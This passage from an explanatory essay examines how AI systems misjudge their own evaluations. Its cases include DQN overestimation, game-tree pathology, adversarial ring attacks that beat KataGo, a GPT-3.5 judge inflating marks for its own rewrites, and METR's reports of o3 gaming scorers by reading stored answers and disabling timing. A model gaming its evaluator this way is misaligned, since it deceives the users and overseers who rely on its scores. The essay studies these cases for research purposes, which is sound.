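If the two networks make different mistakes, an action that Q₁ overrates gets an ordinary score from Q₂. But both are copies of one network, so their mistakes are not fully independent, and just after each copying they are identical and the method is ordinary Q-learning again. The method still raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Scores fell in some games and halved in *Centipede*.

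*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), which introduced the remedy, found that it sometimes makes the estimates too low. Many later algorithms deliberately accept this. They train two value networks and learn from the lower of the two estimates, because an action the agent underrates does less damage than one it overrates and keeps choosing.

These agents make mistakes by their own standard, at least while they are learning. Their estimates are forecasts of reward because the learning rule keeps adjusting them towards the reward that arrives. If an agent forecasts 10 and receives 1, the rule uses the difference to adjust the forecast. But each correction also includes the agent's own estimate of the next state, and in the robot's case the flawed estimates outweighed the rewards that should have corrected them. Once training stops, the estimates no longer change, so a network that overrates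 an action will keep overrating it. We call this an error because of how the network learned.

The same experiment also has an outside standard, the published game scores. To keep training stable across games, the researchers limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so an event worth 1,000 points counted the same as an event worth 1. The published scores use the full points. An agent that collected many small rewards and ignored a few large ones might therefore forecast its own reward perfectly and still score poorly. That would be a fault in the rewards the researchers set, whereas the overestimates are errors in the agent's forecasts.

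### Looking further ahead and choosing worse

Programs for games like chess usually can't follow every line of play to the end. They look a fixed number of moves ahead, use an evaluator to score the positions they reach, and work backwards, assuming each player will choose the best move according to those scores. This method, called minimax search, treats the scores as if they were correct. Programmers long assumed that looking further ahead would always improve the choice of move.

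Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of game trees (diagrams of every possible line of play) where searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect in a playable game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board starts with a 1 or 0 placed at random in each square. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second cuts what remains horizontally and does the same, and so on until one square is left. If it contains a 1, whoever moved last wins. The obvious evaluator counts the 1s on the remaining board.

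Nau looked at positions where one of the two available moves keeps a forced win and the other loses it, so choosing at random would be right half the time. He also built an "incremental" version of the game, which has the same rules but boards arranged so that strong positions usually lead to other strong positions. The table gives the chance of choosing correctly with 14 moves left.

| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
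|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 94% |
| 9 | 56% | 97% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |

In Pearl's game, a player who looks 12 moves ahead does no better than a coin flip, while looking one move further guarantees the right choice. The evaluator becomes more accurate towards the end of the game, and with three moves left a player who looks one move ahead chooses correctly 95% of the time. The 12-move search therefore uses more accurate evaluations than a shallower search but still makes worse choices.

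Nau suspected that looking further ahead led to worse play in Pearl's game because the strength of one position is unrelated to the strength of its neighbours. Chess and checkers are more like the incremental game, which may be why their programs play better when they look further ahead. This explanation was incomplete, and in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) described which combinations of factors matter most as a long-standing open question. One remedy, similar to the Bayesian correction of scores, is for the program to estimate how wrong each score might be and pass that estimate up the tree along with the score.

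The player in Pearl's game never learns, so no training rule ties its scores to results. But the count of 1s that misleads it in the middle of the game also determines the winner once one square is left. A player who wants that square to contain a 1, and is misled into leaving a 0, has chosen badly by its own count. This is closer to the counter that wrapped around to zero than to plan C, because the player's aim is clear and its way of estimating progress is poor.

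### KataGo and the ring of stones

Go programs usually play better when they search more, but KataGo, the strongest public one, has a flaw that remained even when it searched ten million positions per move. KataGo trains its neural network by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a search uses both. The network learns its estimates from the results of those games, so they are forecasts in the same sense as DQN's.

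Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internals. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ends the game. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. They then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captured the whole group.

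Go programmers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already strong enough to beat the best human players, but the ring adversary won 97.3% of games against it. At a million visits the adversary won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it won 72%. Searching about 2,400 times as much reduced KataGo's losses by only a quarter. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting a weak spot in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without any computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

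For most of each of these games, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. By hindsight, the standard in the coffee example, KataGo's later estimates contradict its earlier ones, and the result of the game matches the later ones. Neither KataGo's aim nor the rules of Go changed in between.

Whether this is self-exploitation is harder to decide. Under the earlier definition, an agent must act on a score that differs from its best estimate given everything it knows. KataGo has the rules of Go, and the fate of the ring follows from them. A little search reveals the capture one move before it happens, but fifty moves earlier even ten million visits often don't. If "best estimate" means what the program would conclude after a minute of search, then its early estimates may be ordinary mistakes rather than self-exploitation,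 and only the last few moves count as errors it could have avoided.

The diamond agent finds plan C in its own list, whereas an opponent steers KataGo towards the ring. KataGo's own search chooses each move on the way there, because the network rates the resulting positions highly. But the ring seldom came up without an opponent who wanted it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. This supports Charles Foster's point that a planner may rarely come across the plans that would fool it, though that protection ends once something starts searching for them.

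An evaluator can go wrong on a rare pattern even without an opponent. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives an example from a book of Go problems, in which Black has to save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. The solver's network gave badly wrong estimates, including a value of 0.99 for White in one position, possibly because such patterns are rare in its training data. The solver still found the answer, after examining 522,342 positions in one version and 46,557 in another. It could correct these errors because a Go problem has an answer that enough search can prove.

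### Teaching KataGo about rings

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to correct the flaw by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won less and less often, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the corrected program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

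In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, which by then had run for much longer. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the copy. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, in case the network type was causing the weakness.

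| Defended program | Visits | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

The two figures for the arms race come from different adversaries, and the one that won 81% used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. The program with the new type of network also lost to ring attacks. Each defended program generally beat the adversaries it had trained against, so training corrected the evaluator for the attacks it had seen. The correction did not extend to rings of a slightly different shape, although people find all of these rings about equally easy to handle.

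Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against an opponent with the same habits may never learn what they both miss. The developers added outside examples, which helped, but only ones they knew about.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo gives away two of its own, as if it expected to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. This looks a little like plan C, where the agent's world model contains the chemistry but its evaluator takes no account of it. But KataGo's network forecasts winning and failed to use information that bears on that forecast,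 whereas the diamond agent's test may have no use for chemistry at all.

### A model that marks its own essays

Language models can also act as their own evaluators. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both author and judge, starting with 23 human-written college application essays. The judge followed a written rubric to mark each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran for five rounds. Three human readers marked each version by the same rubric. Each reader saw at most one version of any essay, so that expecting later versions to be better couldn't affect their marks.

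When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, its marks for the originals were similar to the readers' marks, but it marked the rewrites much higher than the readers did. In the last round the readers thought the essays had become worse, while the judge's marks stayed high. Grammar was the only item on which both sets of marks kept rising. GPT-4 also inflated its own marks, though less, and the readers thought its essays improved in the later rounds. Two models are too few to show whether stronger models avoid the problem.

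Pan and colleagues varied how much of the earlier exchange the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores drifted away from the readers' scores, and they drifted further when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' was not statistically significant. Too much information therefore can't be the cause, since a pair in which one saw one round and the other saw three had more to read in total than a pair that saw one each. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way.

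The researchers also had the same model mark each essay without the conversation history, as the human readers did. With GPT-3.5, these marks stayed close to the readers' marks. So the model gave the same essay two different marks under the same rubric, and the higher one had guided the rewriting. Treating the mark given without the history as the model's real standard resembles the idea that an agent's real standard is what it would judge under better conditions. But this requires a reason to call those conditions better. Choosing them because the marks agree with the readers' would bring in an outside standard again. A better reason is that the rubric is for marking the essay, and the conversation history isn't part of the essay. That reason comes from the task the researchers set, though, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would accept it and lower its marks.

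The essay writer also revises one draft instead of choosing among many. In practice, developers often have a model write many answers and keep one that a checker passes, and simple arithmetic shows what this does. Suppose a problem is so hard that only 1% of the model's answers are right. The checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the model makes 100 attempts. At least one attempt will almost certainly pass, but the chance that a passing answer is right is

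0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

The search still helps, since a single attempt would have been right only 1% of the time. But a system that treats a pass as success will be wrong about five times in six. On an easy problem, where half of the model's answers are right, 95% of the answers that pass are right, so results on easy problems are a poor guide to how far to trust the checker on hard ones. If the model checks its own answers and misses the same mistakes it makes, it may pass far more than 5% of the wrong ones. If it passed 50% of them, a passing answer to the hard problem would be right only 2% of the time.

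Whether these wrong answers are the system's own mistakes depends on the checker. A proof checker tests whether the argument is valid, and anyone can go through the steps again. An essay has no such steps, and when readers and the judge disagree about its style, the readers' marks matter because the essay is meant to please them.

### Gaming a scorer and disowning it

A model may pursue a high score from a scorer that isn't part of it. Such cases can't show a flaw in the model's own evaluator, but they are evidence about whether a model pursues something other than what it says is right. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, gives many examples from programming and research tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, the OpenAI model o3 had to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. The scorer had already calculated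 the correct answer for comparison, and o3 wrote code that found this answer in the computer's memory and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to run almost instantly.

An early version of o3 exploited its evaluator in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks. This was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could usually read the whole scoring program, and it happened in every run of one of those tasks. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the numerical calculation matched what the user intended, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions matched the user's intentions.

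The ten answers respond to a question about the user, and a model can know the user's standard without sharing it, just as the diamond agent can know its designer's. METR also found that models claim they would never cheat this way. That claim is closer to a statement of the model's own standard, but training teaches models to say such things, so it is hard to tell whether a model is committed to the standard or repeating a learned phrase.

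METR then told o3 more clearly what the user wanted. They added four different instructions to one task, ran each version 20 times, and recorded how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still included such a plan. When the instruction described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of the 20 runs still included one. METR admits that this story was contrived and that the model may have seen through it. The results still count against the idea that o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted, because an agent that valued the user's intention and had merely misread it would have changed its plan when told.

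Another of METR's examples does show a mistake by almost any standard. In one programming contest task, the model often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere it could reach and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted this as cheating, reasoning that the habit probably came from training, but even an agent that cared only about its score would have wasted its effort.

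METR points out that the model receives no reward for its scores in METR's tests. Its behaviour there suggests habits that earned reward during training. This fits Foster's picture of an actor that follows what its critic once strengthened, without using the critic again. It also makes it doubtful that the model aims for a high score the way a grader-optimizer does.

### A test that nobody in these experiments ran

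The cases can be sorted by what happened when the system was given whatever researchers compared its scores with.

| System | What the researchers compared its score or plan with | What happened when the system received it |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Reward actually collected | Training moved its estimates towards it, though its other estimates interfered |
| Player in Pearl's game | Which moves keep a forced win | Chose correctly once its search reached far enough |
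| KataGo | Results of games | Learned to handle the rings it practised on, but not variations |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | Human readers' marks | Never received them |
| o3 | The user's intention | Still planned to cheat in most runs |

The first three systems made mistakes by standards that their own workings respond to, even though their designers set those standards. For GPT-3.5 and o3, the evidence shows only that they fell short of a standard that people applied to them. The case of GPT-3.5 is less certain than that of o3, because the marks it gave afresh contradicted the ones it gave during the rewriting.

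None of these studies tests the difference directly or lets a system choose between evaluators. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied whether estimates were accurate, and the Go researchers studied whether a strong program was safe from attack. Neither group needed to ask whether the system itself had a reason to care.

Researchers could test this directly, for example by letting the model choose, before an essay series begins, between the judge that shares its history and the fresh one, and explaining that the first tends to inflate its marks. Choosing the fresh judge would lower the model's marks. A model that aims to write good essays has reason to accept this, just as the diamond agent with an estimating evaluator would give up stones for the jeweller's opinion, while a model that only wants high marks has reason to choose the first judge.

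The choice would have to affect what the model does next, because otherwise it would be just another question the model has been trained to answer politely. Researchers would also need to vary how many marks the model loses by choosing the fresh judge. If it chooses that judge when it loses no marks but not when it loses even one, they learn very little about what its marks are for.
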